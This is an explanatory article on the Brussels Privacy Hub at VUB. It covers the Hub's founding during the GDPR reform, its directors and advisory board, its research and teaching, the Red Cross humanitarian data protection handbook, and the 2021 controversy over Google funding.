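# The Brussels Privacy Hub: founding, structure, directors and funding

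## Why the Hub was founded at VUB in 2014

The Brussels Privacy Hub is an academic research centre for data protection and privacy law. It is part of Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS), a research group in the law faculty of the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Christopher Kuner, a practising lawyer, and Paul De Hert, a VUB law professor, founded it in 2014. Its archived website lists its main goals as high-quality privacy research, bringing together leading thinkers from around the world, and an open exchange of ideas among people with a stake in the subject. The same page describes the location as an asset because the EU takes its key data protection decisions in Brussels, and these influence law elsewhere. The EU was partway through rewriting its data protection rules in 2014.

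### Data protection and privacy

Data protection law governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people, but does not forbid them to do so. Peter Hustinx, who checked how EU institutions handled personal data as European Data Protection Supervisor from 2004 to 2014, wrote in *EU Data Protection Law* (2014) that lawmakers wanted safeguards that would apply whenever someone used information technology to process information about individuals. Despite the name, he wrote, the main aim was to protect the people, not the data.

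Data protection grew out of dissatisfaction with the older right to privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, protects private and family life, home and correspondence. In the early 1970s the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind that convention, concluded that Article 8 was poorly suited to computers. It was unclear exactly what "private life" covered, and the article dealt mostly with interference by public authorities and did little to prevent companies from misusing personal information. The Council eventually responded with Convention 108 of 1981, the first binding international agreement on data protection. Under it, organisations must process personal data fairly and lawfully, for specified purposes, and keep the data accurate. People can ask to see what an organisation holds about them and have errors corrected.

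The rights to privacy and data protection overlap but are not the same. Convention 108 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual, so a shop's delivery list falls under data protection law even if it contains nothing intimate. But a neighbour who peers through a window invades someone's privacy without processing any data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000 and binding since December 2009, lists the rights separately, with private life in Article 7 and the protection of personal data in Article 8.

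The extent of the difference between the two rights was still unsettled when the Hub opened. Hustinx argued that merely processing someone's data does not interfere with the Charter's Article 8. An interference arises only when one of the main safeguards is missing, such as a legitimate legal basis or supervision by an independent authority. The EU's Court of Justice tended instead to read Articles 7 and 8 together, as it did in 2010 when it struck down rules requiring the online publication of details about people who received farm subsidies. Hustinx agreed with the result but worried that the combined reading would keep Article 8 from reaching its full potential. Specialists were still discussing the problem five years later, when González Fuster and Hijmans (2019) prepared a paper for an international workshop on how the two rights connect.

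### Brussels in 2014

The main EU data protection law at the time was a directive from 1995. A directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own legislation, so the national laws differed. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both had to approve the proposal.

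Parliament took two years to agree on its version of the law. Its members tabled 3,998 amendments (Moulonguet, *What drives the European Parliament*, 2016) and approved a text on 12 March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions. The governments moved more slowly. According to the timeline in Hunton & Williams' *Hunton Guide to the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2015), ministers settled the law's territorial reach in June 2014, and by October they had agreed only in part on the "risk-based approach", the idea that riskier uses of data should carry greater duties. The Council reached its overall position on 15 June 2015, and three-way negotiations began nine days later (European Data Protection Supervisor, *Europe’s big opportunity*, 2015). The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016 (European Data Protection Board, *Marking 10 years of the GDPR*), and it has applied since May 2018.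 The Hub therefore started work after Parliament had voted but while governments could still change a good deal of the law.

The digital rights campaign group EDRi reported in *Lobby groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013) that Viviane Reding, the Commission vice-president, had described the lobbying over the data protection reform as the most aggressive she had ever witnessed. EDRi pointed to amendments that Parliament's internal market committee had adopted from papers by Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce. One weakened the requirement of explicit consent, and another softened the penalties for companies that abuse personal data. Hastings reported in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'* (2013) that campaigners had also accused three British MEPs of copying company proposals into 22 to 25 per cent of their amendments.

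EDRi took a side in the dispute, so its account needs some corroboration, which Moulonguet's interviews provide. A Parliament official told him that about 90 per cent of the amendments came from industry, and Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member who steered the legislation, agreed. The figure is an estimate by two insiders, one of them firmly in favour of strong data protection, and nobody seems to have checked it with a count. The interviews also show that consumer and digital rights groups lobbied hard. Moulonguet attributed Parliament's fairly protective text less to lobbying than to Albrecht and the civil liberties committee, which filtered proposals from all sides.

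Outside events had also made privacy more pressing and given researchers new law to study. Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about American surveillance came up unprompted in six of Moulonguet's nine interviews. In April 2014 the Court of Justice annulled an EU law that made telecoms companies retain communications data for the police. A month later, in the Google Spain case, it held that people could require a search engine to remove certain links from the results of searches for their names. Google received 91,000 removal requests within two months, a figure that Bert-Jaap Koops, a law professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, quotes in *The trouble with European data protection law* (2014).

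### LSTS and its conference

VUB already had people who studied it. LSTS's *About us* gives 2003 as the group's founding year and names Serge Gutwirth and Paul De Hert as its first leaders. Most of its expertise is legal, but its members also work with philosophy, computer science and the social study of technology. Gloria González Fuster and Mireille Hildebrandt led it jointly from 2019 to February 2024, and González Fuster now chairs it alone. (The profile *Law Science Technology and Society* on researchportal.be still names both women as directors.)

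LSTS is also the main organiser of Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), an annual conference in Brussels. Research groups from VUB, the University of Namur and Tilburg University started it in 2007. By January 2014 it had grown to more than 55 panels over three days, according to its programme, *Reforming Data Protection* (2014). De Hert wrote the welcome. Kuner sat on a panel about the remaining technical problems in the GDPR proposal, with a software industry representative and officials from the European Data Protection Supervisor's office and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

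Brussels already had a place where academics, regulators, companies and campaigners met to talk about privacy. CPDP (2013) described its mission in much the same terms that the Hub would use, as a gathering of all relevant stakeholders in an atmosphere of independence. This makes the case for a second institution less obvious. The most likely reason for founding one is that a conference lasts three days and depends on research done elsewhere, whereas a centre can employ researchers, host visitors and work on a legal question all year. De Hert evidently saw room for several bodies, since in 2014 he also co-founded Privacy Salon, a non-profit that draws on the LSTS network and aims to raise public awareness of privacy, partly through exhibitions.

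### The founders

De Hert came to data protection from human rights and criminal law. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes him as a full-time professor whose subjects include constitutionalism and surveillance law, and who has a second post at Tilburg. He brought the university base, the research group and the conference, CPDP. CPDP's *Organisation 2025* (2025) still lists him as one of the conference's two directors.

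Kuner took law degrees at Notre Dame and New York University, studied in Cologne, and received a doctorate from Tilburg in 2012. He had spent most of his career in law firms. He was a partner in the Brussels office of Hunton & Williams before he moved to Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, an American firm long associated with Silicon Valley, where he was senior privacy counsel when the Hub opened. As a scholar he specialised in the law on sending personal data between countries, which the IAPP review *Erecting a New Legal Edifice* called his life work thus far. Oxford University Press had published the book under review, *Transborder Data Flows and Data Privacy Law*, in 2013. He had also founded *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford journal that he edited for fourteen years. From 2014 to 2023 he was both a VUB professor and director of the Hub, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's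 *Christopher Kuner*.

Kuner also chaired the data protection task force of the International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, for ten years. In that role he negotiated standard contract terms for international data transfers that the European Commission approved. When he joined Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the firm's announcement, *Christopher Kuner Joins the Firm's Brussels Office*, presented his activity in business associations as a strength. He had helped companies argue about data protection, so he was well placed to see what the debate lacked. But that work also gave outsiders a reason to want more than his word that the Hub would be neutral.

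### Kuner's case for a neutral platform

In a 2014 interview with the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), Kuner said that Brussels lacked a "more objective, neutral platform" for examining legal issues in privacy, and that the legal debate about regulation was not as good as it could be. He had heard people in the EU institutions complain about the stream of papers they received from companies and business associations: "Why can't they be more objective?"

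The only evidence for that complaint is Kuner's retelling in an interview meant to introduce his new centre. He was speaking to the IAPP, which was friendly to the Hub (one of its board members and one former member sat on the Hub's advisory board). The complaint is still plausible, because if anything like 90 per cent of the amendments in Parliament came from industry, officials had good reason to want analysis from someone who wasn't working for a client. But Kuner's description is a little one-sided, since the complaint he passed on concerned only business, and the campaign groups on the other side were also organised and partisan.

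He promised that the Hub would be different. It would have no preset agenda or desired outcome, and it would avoid any kind of lobbying. Its founders hoped to raise money from a mix of sources, including EU and national research funds and unrestricted grants from companies, so that no single funder could compromise its objectivity. It would study questions beyond EU law, such as how data protection rules affect international humanitarian organisations, and draw on computer science, economics and sociology. In a newsletter, the Brussels Privacy Hub (2016) repeated the commitment more firmly, describing its work as "neutral, transparent" and bound by the highest standards of ethics and impartiality.

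Kuner also wanted policymakers to listen, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on lobbying. He told the IAPP that the EU often commissions academic studies, but he wondered how many of them officials file away and never open again. He hoped to "get outside of the formal process of doing studies" and have researchers and policymakers talk to each other directly. Lobbyists also work through direct, informal contact with officials. The Hub would differ from them by not seeking a particular result, but an outsider cannot observe that directly. The best available checks are who pays for the research and whether its conclusions ever displease those funders. Kuner's own goal was modest, and he would count it as a victory if researchers and policymakers talked, whether or not any law changed.

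### The first workshop

The Hub held its first public event, a workshop on the proposed GDPR, on 28 October 2014. The workshop coincided with a special issue of Kuner's journal, *International Data Privacy Law*. The speakers were academics and Waltraut Kotschy, a former Austrian data protection regulator. Kuner called the contributions provocative, and the organisers put all the slides online.

De Hert's own paper, *The EU data protection reform and the (forgotten) use of criminal sanctions* (2014), dealt with punishment. The proposal would make administrative penalties mandatory across the EU but still let each member state choose whether to make breaches of data protection law a crime. De Hert found it odd that the EU was so timid and "1995-ish" about criminal law when it had chosen a regulation to harmonise almost everything and the Lisbon Treaty had given it greater powers. He offered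 some explanations and considered what member states might do with this freedom.

In *The myths pertaining to the proposed General Data Protection Regulation* (2014), Peter Blume, a Danish law professor, argued that the political debate about the reform had created an illusion of stronger protection than people would get. He expected national rules to move closer together, but with considerable differences remaining even under a single regulation. He also thought that ordinary people, and the organisations that had to comply, would be unable to understand the text.

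Neither a company nor a campaign group would have paid for these positions. Business groups had been trying to soften the penalties in the proposal, while De Hert was asking why the EU had not gone further. Campaigners wanted a strong regulation and needed people to believe in it, so Blume's scepticism was no use to them either. Koops, writing in the same issue of the journal, was harsher than both and called European data protection law a dead letter that the reform would fail to revive. He thought it a myth that people control their data by ticking consent boxes. But he regretted that both Parliament and the Council had deleted a clause making consent invalid where one side holds much more power than the other. EDRi had complained the year before, when the internal market committee voted to delete the same clause.

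## How the Hub was organised and what it did under its founders, 2014 to 2021

The Hub was a small unit within LSTS, which was part of VUB's Faculty of Law and Criminology. According to the Hub's governance page, most of its members were on VUB's payroll, full-time or part-time, through the faculty and LSTS. VUB's legal department checked and signed the Hub's agreements with outside funders, which suggests that the Hub could not make its own contracts.

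### Who ran it

Kuner and De Hert made the Hub's decisions as its co-directors and the only two members of its board of directors. Any other check on them had to come from LSTS, the faculty or the university. LSTS was a weak check for the Hub's first five years because De Hert and Gutwirth still led it.

That changed in mid-June 2019, when González Fuster and Hildebrandt took over from them. LSTS announced at the time that De Hert would remain a member, and he co-directed the Hub until October 2021. The Hub and its parent group now had different leaders, though they knew each other well. González Fuster coordinated the Hub's summer school and had sat on its advisory board.

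Amy Weatherburn, a PhD candidate, handled the daily work as managing director from the beginning and left after finishing her PhD. The news archive of the Brussels Privacy Hub (2022) records that on 1 October 2020 the co-directors credited her hard work with helping to get the Hub started. Alessandra Calvi, another doctoral researcher, succeeded her and probably stayed until some time in 2021, since Muhammed Demircan had the job by that December. Other PhD candidates each looked after one activity. The staff page of the Brussels Privacy Hub, which dates from shortly after De Hert stepped down, lists Lina Jasmontaite as coordinator of education, Alessandro Ortalda of training and Laura Drechsler of the doctoral seminars. Relying on doctoral researchers must have kept costs low, but it also meant that the Hub could expect to lose its most experienced organisers when they graduated.

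LSTS had other labs that are easily confused with the Hub. The d.pia.lab specialises in impact assessments, in which an organisation works out a project's risks to people's privacy before starting it. Its *Data Protection Policy* (2024) places it directly under LSTS and describes VUB as its funder. The Cyber and Data Security Lab works on cybersecurity law, and the Health and Ageing Law Lab on health. Their membership overlapped with the Hub's. Calvi, for example, belonged to both the Hub and the d.pia.lab. The Hub also ran joint events with all three labs, including a workshop on EU cybersecurity law in October 2019.

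This overlap makes it hard to say exactly what the Hub produced. For instance, its news archive includes a 2021 guide to the GDPR for small businesses, but the partners in that project were LSTS, the Hungarian data protection authority and the research company Trilateral Research.

### The advisory board

The first newsletter of the Brussels Privacy Hub, from January 2016, lists twelve advisers.

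| Type of member | Number | Names and affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 3 | Gloria González Fuster (VUB), Colin Bennett (University of Victoria, Canada), Paul Schwartz (University of California, Berkeley) |
| Company staff | 3 | Marisa Jimenez (Google), Corinna Schulze (SAP), JoAnn Stonier (MasterCard) |
| Regulators | 2 | Willem Debeuckelaere (Belgian Privacy Commission), Hielke Hijmans (office of the European Data Protection Supervisor) |
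| Campaign and advocacy groups | 2 | Jens-Henrik Jeppesen (Center for Democracy & Technology), Raegan MacDonald (Access Now) |
| Policy foundation | 1 | Martin Abrams (Information Accountability Foundation) |
| Member of the European Parliament | 1 | Sophie in 't Veld |

The board's mix of members fits Kuner's idea of a neutral platform reasonably well, since no group had a majority. But companies had as many seats as universities, and all three companies gave money to the Hub or its events at some point. Schulze was SAP's director of EU government relations, so she represented the company to the same officials the Hub hoped to reach. Among the academics, Bennett and Schwartz worked in North America, and González Fuster was a colleague of the two directors. This left the board without an academic from another European university, who would have been well placed to judge the Hub's research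 on EU law.

The advisers, who included representatives of Google and Access Now, had little formal power and could not order or stop a study. The Hub described its work as "informed by" their input, and its governance page mentions no vote, veto or say over budgets or appointments.

The advisers mainly contributed contacts and a willingness to take part in events. Debeuckelaere taught at the first summer school, and in January 2017 he and In 't Veld spoke at an event on airline passenger data that opened that year's CPDP conference. Jeppesen moderated a debate on copyright in November 2018, and MacDonald, by then at Mozilla, was one of the speakers.

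Hijmans became much more involved than the others, taking a part-time post at the Hub and chairing many of its public debates. In March 2019 the Belgian Parliament appointed him to head the chamber that imposes sanctions at the national data protection authority, and he kept his affiliation with the Hub, according to LSTS's *Hielke Hijmans*. This gave the Hub an expert with regulatory authority, but it also meant that an official who could fine companies held a post at a centre that took money from companies. A centre that promises neutrality has to be able to explain such ties, although none of the Hub's published material suggests that this one influenced a case.

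### Debates, papers and teaching

Kuner had wanted researchers and policymakers to talk to each other directly, and the Hub's reading group came closest to that. It first met in July 2015 at the office of the European Data Protection Supervisor. A small group of Brussels experts from the EU institutions, universities and data protection authorities discussed recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights, keeping to legal rather than political questions. Participation was by invitation only, and the Hub's description of the group does not mention companies or campaigners. This shielded the discussions from lobbying but also kept them out of public view.

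Most other events were more open. In March 2016, a month before the EU adopted the GDPR, the Hub began a series of workshops on how the law would work in practice. By February 2017 it had published summaries of seven of them, on subjects such as the law's territorial scope, freedom of expression and scientific research (Brussels Privacy Hub, 2017). A 2018 series dealt with police access to data. Its June session, on encryption, had speakers from the European Commission, Mozilla, the University of Antwerp and the Belgian federal prosecutor's office.

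At the Meet the Author debates, which were running by December 2017, writers presented a recent book or article to a critical audience. In June 2018 Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, presented his work on "adequacy", the test by which the Commission decides whether a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Greenleaf had questioned whether Japan and South Korea met the test, and he thought trade agreements threatened it. Fabian Delcros, from the Commission's justice department, was one of the two respondents. This was the conversation Kuner had hoped for, and unlike the reading group it had an audience. The Hub posted summaries of these debates, and often videos.

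The working papers started in November 2014. In the first, *The data protection regime applying to the inter-agency cooperation and future architecture* (2014), the lawyers De Hert and Papakonstantinou looked for gaps in the rules on sharing data between EU criminal justice bodies such as Europol and Eurojust. The series had reached number 26 by September 2020. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *Working Paper Guidelines* give a length of 15 to 20 pages and list De Hert, Kuner and Gutwirth as the editorial board. The directors were thus editing their own centre's series, and De Hert co-wrote at least five of the 26 papers. That is common enough for working papers, which scholars use to circulate research early, but it means publication in the series is little evidence of a paper's quality.

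Two of the papers offer a small test of the Hub's independence. In August 2018 De Hert and Irene Kamara wrote about "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Critics often called it a loophole, but De Hert and Kamara argued that it was as sound a basis as the others when read together with the law's general principles. Most companies would have welcomed that conclusion. Two years later De Hert and Angela Aguinaldo published a paper on American data companies and European police, and its title called their relationship "a decade of cooperation free from law". A technology company would probably not have commissioned that paper. The two papers did not both suit the same side, though they are too few to prove that the whole series was impartial.

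Visiting scholars stayed for between a few days and about two months, and many came from Asia. Hiroshi Miyashita of Chuo University in Tokyo, who visited in April and May 2016, told the Brussels Privacy Hub (2016) that he had found more similarities than differences between Japanese and European law. He thought Japan still relied mostly on social norms and could learn from Europe's stronger enforcement. Haksoo Ko of Seoul National University, who came that July, found that many people in Brussels wanted to know about South Korean data protection law but had little to read on it. Miyashita later hosted Kuner as a visiting professor in Tokyo in late 2017.

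The Hub's first summer school, a five-day course called *Getting to grips with the GDPR*, began on 4 July 2016. It was for people who already knew the field, such as lawyers, compliance officers, campaigners and young researchers, and it filled up. The Brussels Privacy Hub's *Summer School 2016* (2016) lists 17 lecturers, eight of whom had a post at VUB. The others included a Commission official, a regulator, a lawyer from Hunton & Williams, a Pfizer employee and a member of the Dutch digital rights group Vrijschrift. Participants also visited the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Hub repeated the course every summer and later renamed it the Summer Academy for Global Privacy Law.

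The Hub became involved in regular university teaching later. From the academic year 2018-19, it helped to provide the Data Law option in the LLM in International and European Law, a one-year advanced master's degree run by VUB's Institute for European Studies. The option consisted of a course on data protection law, a course on EU data policies and a case study on global privacy law.

### The Red Cross handbook

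The Hub's most substantial project under its founders was a handbook for aid organisations, developed with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that helps victims of armed conflict. Work began before the Hub had held any public events, and VUB dates the start to July 2014.

Aid workers collect a lot of personal data. They may take fingerprints to register displaced people, send cash to mobile phones, or use satellite images to follow a population on the move. In a war, an armed group can use the same information to choose whom to attack and to find them. Kuner wrote *Creating international frameworks for data protection* (2017) with Massimo Marelli, who ran the ICRC's data protection office. They traced the demand for guidance to *Aiding Surveillance*, a 2013 report by the campaign group Privacy International, and to a resolution that the world's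 data protection authorities adopted in Amsterdam in 2015. The authorities warned in the resolution that governments might press aid organisations to hand over data for migration control or the fight against terrorism.

International organisations with a humanitarian mandate generally have immunity from the courts of the countries where they work, so they handle data under their own rules. Kuner and Marelli pointed out that this immunity may be the first line of protection for a refugee's data, because it lets the organisation refuse a government's demand. Ordinary charities do not have this immunity. There was also no clear worldwide framework for data protection, so the *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* drew on several texts, including Convention 108, the GDPR and United Nations guidelines from 1990, without relying on any one of them. The handbook was only guidance and,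 according to the ICRC's page on it, did not replace the law or an organisation's own policies.

The partners developed the text in workshops in Brussels and Geneva, the first in June 2015. Joseph Cannataci, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, spoke at two workshops in June 2016 on biometrics (identification by physical features such as fingerprints) and mobile cash. The Brussels Privacy Hub (2016) scheduled the fifth and sixth workshops, on cloud services and mass text messaging, for that September. The drafting committee included the UN refugee agency and the International Organization for Migration, which would have to follow the advice, and the Swiss data protection authority and the office of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which might judge the results.

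The first edition of Kuner and Marelli's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* came out in July 2017 and had 164 pages. Its first part covers the general principles of data protection and how emergencies complicate them. Consent, for example, is a weaker legal basis for using data when a person needs food and can hardly refuse to register for it. An organisation protecting the victims of a conflict may have to limit people's access to their own data to keep others safe. It may also need to keep records for much longer than usual so that someone can later establish what happened. Kuner and Marelli argued that mistakes with data could do more harm in emergencies than elsewhere. The second part applies the principles to particular technologies, including drones, biometrics, cash transfers and messaging apps.

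New technology soon made that list out of date. The Hub and the ICRC started work on a new edition in October 2018 and held three more rounds of workshops between February and June 2019. They planned to publish it in January 2020 but published it on 3 June. Kuner, Marelli and colleagues nearly doubled the book's length, to 307 pages, with new chapters on digital identity, social media, blockchain, internet access as a form of aid, and artificial intelligence. Two researchers who worked with the Hub, Jasmontaite and Júlia Zomignani Barboza, were among the authors. The advice on biometrics was cautious. Biometric Update's *Red Cross sees benefits and risk in biometrics use for humanitarian operations* summarised it as a call for an impact assessment and other safeguards whenever biometrics are used.

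About 1,000 people attended the twelve-hour online launch of the Red Cross data protection handbook in September 2020, according to Yale Daily News' *New Red Cross data protection guide has a Yale connection* (2020). Nathaniel Raymond, a Yale lecturer, told the newspaper that the handbook was about how humanitarians use technologies, because the technologies themselves are not unique to them. He also called it a key tool for building trust with affected people, though his praise is not independent because he helped write the handbook.

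There is better evidence that aid organisations took up the handbook. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data lists it among the recommended resources on its *Data Policy* page, and CartONG, a French organisation that helps aid groups manage data, took some of the definitions in its own toolbox from the second edition. A French translation appeared in 2021, and the partners were preparing Arabic, Japanese, Russian and Spanish versions. This shows that specialists in the sector consult the handbook, but no one appears to have measured whether field staff collect less data or guard it better as a result.

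The partnership did not outlast the founders' period. Cambridge University Press published the handbook's third edition, with a text current to December 2022. In its *Acknowledgements*, Marelli described the handbook as a joint publication with the Hub only up to the second edition. He thanked Kuner first, and Kuner stayed on the book's advisory group, but with "formerly VUB" after his name. The academic partners Marelli thanked were now at Maastricht, Lausanne and Zurich. The project seems to have depended more on Kuner than on the Hub, although Jasmontaite and Zomignani Barboza contributed again.

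## Who paid for the Hub, and the 2021 dispute over Google's money

The Hub received some funding from the Red Cross, but most of its support came from other sources. According to the Hub's governance page, it relied mainly on LSTS's resources, research grants and private donations, with some additional income from training. The page gives no amounts, but it lists Google as the largest private donor, both historically and when the page was written.

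### Where the money came from

VUB's own contribution is the hardest to measure. Most of the Hub's members were VUB employees, but the Hub could use gifts and earned income to cover all or part of a salary, including a doctoral researcher's. Company money may therefore have funded some of the salaries VUB paid. The same income paid for visiting scholars and for the rooms, catering, travel and speakers' fees at events.

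Some of the research money came from sources other than companies. VUB's research funds fully supported certain members through projects that had won competitive calls, such as ALTEP-DP, a study of enforcement and jurisdiction in EU data protection law. Laura Drechsler, a doctoral researcher at the Hub, won a fellowship from the Flemish public research funder FWO, according to her Hub profile. Her project, on people's rights over data that crosses borders, ran from October 2018 to September 2022, according to researchportal.be. Grants like these would have continued if Google had stopped giving, so they made the Hub less dependent on any one company.

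The Hub also earned income from training. It taught a Legal Technologist Programme for lawyers at Deloitte Amsterdam, ran IAPP training for data protection officers, and held a yearly summer course. The regular price of the five-day 2026 Summer Academy was €1,800, with a €1,400 rate for people who booked by the end of March, according to the Brussels Privacy Hub's *Beyond the Omnibus*. From April, staff of the EU institutions paid €1,400 and doctoral students €900.

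### The symposium and its sponsors

Companies also sponsored the Brussels Privacy Symposium, a conference that the Hub has organised since 2016 with the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. The Hub's governance page lists Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft, SAP, TomTom, BigID, Mastercard, OneTrust and ITI, a trade association for technology companies. Google is not on this list, but the list is incomplete. Crossing also supported an early edition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium Sponsors* describes Crossing as a collaborative project with the German Research Foundation.

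Sponsors of the Brussels Privacy Symposium paid modest sums. A gold sponsorship cost $10,000 in 2023 and bought a logo on the event's publicity, a table at the venue and public thanks from the organisers (Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium Sponsorship* (2023)). Packages for 2025 cost between $3,500 and $7,500 (Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium* (2025)). Future of Privacy Forum sold the packages in both years, so it is unclear how much of this money, if any, reached the Hub.

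Under the Hub's rules, sponsors took no part in organising the programme, though they could present their materials during coffee breaks. Their employees could still lead workshops and speak on panels. Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, sponsored the lunch in 2025, and its head of privacy co-led a workshop that afternoon on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own (Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2025*). Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2026* lists two Microsoft employees as leaders of a workshop on the same subject in October 2026, and speakers from Apple and Prosus on the panels.

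None of this shows that a company bought a speaking slot. Both programmes also included regulators and campaigners, who could attend free, while companies outside the think tank's membership paid for tickets. A conference about technology law would be worse without anyone from a technology company. Still, a ban on organising the programme is narrower than it sounds, because it does not by itself rule out company speakers.

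### The Hub's funding rules

The Hub refused grants that limited its ability to do research, and took on outside requests only if they fitted its own agenda. It accepted donations as unrestricted gifts. For sponsored research or activities, it signed agreements with specific guarantees of academic independence, and VUB's legal department reviewed all the agreements.

A donor that makes an unrestricted gift cannot demand a particular study or ask for its money back when it dislikes a result, but it can decline to give again. In *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the research group AlgorithmWatch describes a case at the Technical University of Munich, where Facebook had announced an unconditional $7.5 million grant. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that Facebook could withhold the money from year to year if it disliked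 the institute's staff. Nobody has reported such a clause at VUB, but any yearly contribution gives the recipient some reason to keep the donor happy, even without one.

A researcher can cite written guarantees if a sponsor interferes, but outsiders would have to read them to know how strong they are. In the legal review, a university lawyer could strike out a clause that let a sponsor block publication, but would not be in a position to notice that a centre had quietly stopped asking certain questions. VUB also stood to gain from the gifts its lawyers were reviewing.

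The governance page sets no limit on how much one donor could give. A published limit on any one company's share would have done much to settle the argument that followed.

### The New Statesman investigation

In July 2021 the British magazine New Statesman reported that six academic institutes in the EU had taken tens of millions of pounds from Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft over five years. The Hub was one of the institutes it examined. *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021) focused on Kuner's post, the VUB chair in International and European Data Privacy and Security Law. VUB founded this as a sponsored chair in 2015, with outside partners helping to pay for it. VUB's *About the chair* lists the Hub first among the chair's activities, so money for the chair and money for the Hub are hard to tell apart.

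| What Clarke and colleagues reported | Reply |
|---|---|
| The Hub was "primarily Google-funded". | Kuner: a range of sources, not only industry, covered the Hub's expenses, including his position. VUB did not answer several requests for the total that Google had given. |
| A 2019 VUB brochure named Google as the partner for Kuner's chair. | Kuner: he had never seen the brochure and disagreed with it, and Google had not established the chair. VUB: Google still funded the chair and had given at least €50,000 a year. |
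| Kuner's profile and the page for the chair did not mention Google. | Kuner: the Hub disclosed its funders on its governance page. VUB: it was updating its policies and would post more information shortly. |
| A member of Google's EU policy team sat on the advisory board. | The article gives no reply. |
| Kuner also worked for Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, whose clients include Google. | Kuner: legal rules prevented him from naming clients he had represented, and he had turned down all offers of personal work, including for technology companies. |
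| A 2014 brochure promised that sponsors would "have input into the work" of the Hub, although its management would make the decisions. | Kuner: he was not familiar with the brochure. |
| The 2019 brochure called chairs a partnership and invited partners to join in lectures and workshops. | Kuner: nobody had consulted him, and the brochure did not reflect the Hub's policies. |
| The Hub set out to influence policy, despite Kuner's promise in 2014 to avoid lobbying. | Kuner: nobody had ever alleged that its work supported the agenda of the big technology companies, and achievements such as the Red Cross handbook had nothing to do with them. |

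Kuner supported his denial about the chair by saying that his time at VUB predated any funding from Google. The dates partly support him, since researchportal.be lists him at VUB from December 2013, more than a year before the chair existed. But he could have joined first and received Google's support later, and he did not deny that Google paid for part of his position. VUB's spokesperson also told the magazine that Google's money had helped to "establish and maintain" the post, which is hard to reconcile with Kuner's account.

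His replies about the two brochures are believable, since academics don't usually write their university's marketing, but they are not very reassuring. If he is right, VUB was offering sponsors a kind of involvement that the centre's director had never agreed to. The university still advertises chairs in much the same way. VUB's *What is a chair?* tells companies that a research team "performs research for your company" and lists the university's prestige among the benefits. VUB's Innovation and Valorisation Council must approve new chairs, which is a further check, but the advertised benefits are quite different from the Hub's idea of an unrestricted gift.

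### How much of the money was Google's?

The Hub acknowledged that Google was its largest private donor, but Google could be that and still provide only a small part of the budget. For example, if private gifts made up a fifth of the Hub's income and half of that came from Google, Google would have provided a tenth of the total. "Primarily Google-funded" is a much stronger claim, presumably meaning that Google paid for more than half, or at least for more than anyone else did. Clarke and colleagues give no budget to support it.

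The one published figure, a minimum of €50,000 a year, doesn't establish how much Google gave. At that rate, Google would have given €300,000 between 2015 and 2020 if it paid every year. The yearly amount is roughly what 28 full-price places at the 2026 Summer Academy would bring in before costs, and it would not have covered most of the cost of two professors, a managing director and several doctoral researchers. VUB's spokesperson said that Google had given at least this much "like other industry partners", which could mean that other companies were also paying for Kuner's chair, or just that this was the usual minimum for a VUB chair. Google may have given more, and it may have made separate gifts to the Hub.

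Whether Google "primarily" funded the Hub also depends on what counts as the Hub's budget. Google could well have been the main source of the money the Hub raised for itself, but probably not of a budget that includes the salaries VUB paid from its own funds. Neither total has been published, so the magazine's phrase remains unproven.

The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin was more open about its funding than the Hub. It received almost €14 million from Google between 2012 and 2021, far more than the Hub is known to have received. It published enough about its finances for the American watchdog Campaign for Accountability to estimate, in *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, that close to three-quarters of its funding came from Google.

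### Did the money affect the research?

Nobody has produced evidence that Google changed the Hub's findings. Clarke and colleagues cite no papers by the Hub, and researchers at the institutes they investigated said they felt no outward pressure to go easy on their funders. The Hub's working papers show no consistent bias either, and at least one criticised how American data companies cooperated with police.

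Campaign for Accountability had already looked for this kind of influence across Europe in a report that its Tech Transparency Project dates to March 2018. The report does not name the Hub, VUB, Kuner or De Hert. Its main Belgian case is Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank that Google joined as a corporate member in 2014. In 2015 Renda published several papers against the European Commission's competition case, none of which disclosed Google's support. In 2016 he became the first holder of a Google chair at the College of Europe in Bruges.

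That sequence does not prove that Google changed Renda's mind, because he may already have held those views. But it is much more evidence than anyone has gathered about the Hub. The absence of the Hub from the report shouldn't be taken to clear it. The report came out a year before VUB's brochure named Google as the partner for Kuner's chair, so its researchers may not have known about the connection.

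Influence on which questions researchers ask is harder to detect. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, told the New Statesman that company money can affect "the kind of questions you ask yourself". An anonymous academic thought that companies tend to look for researchers who already agree with them. A company that does this doesn't need to ask anyone to change a conclusion, because it can simply help those researchers do more work and meet more officials.

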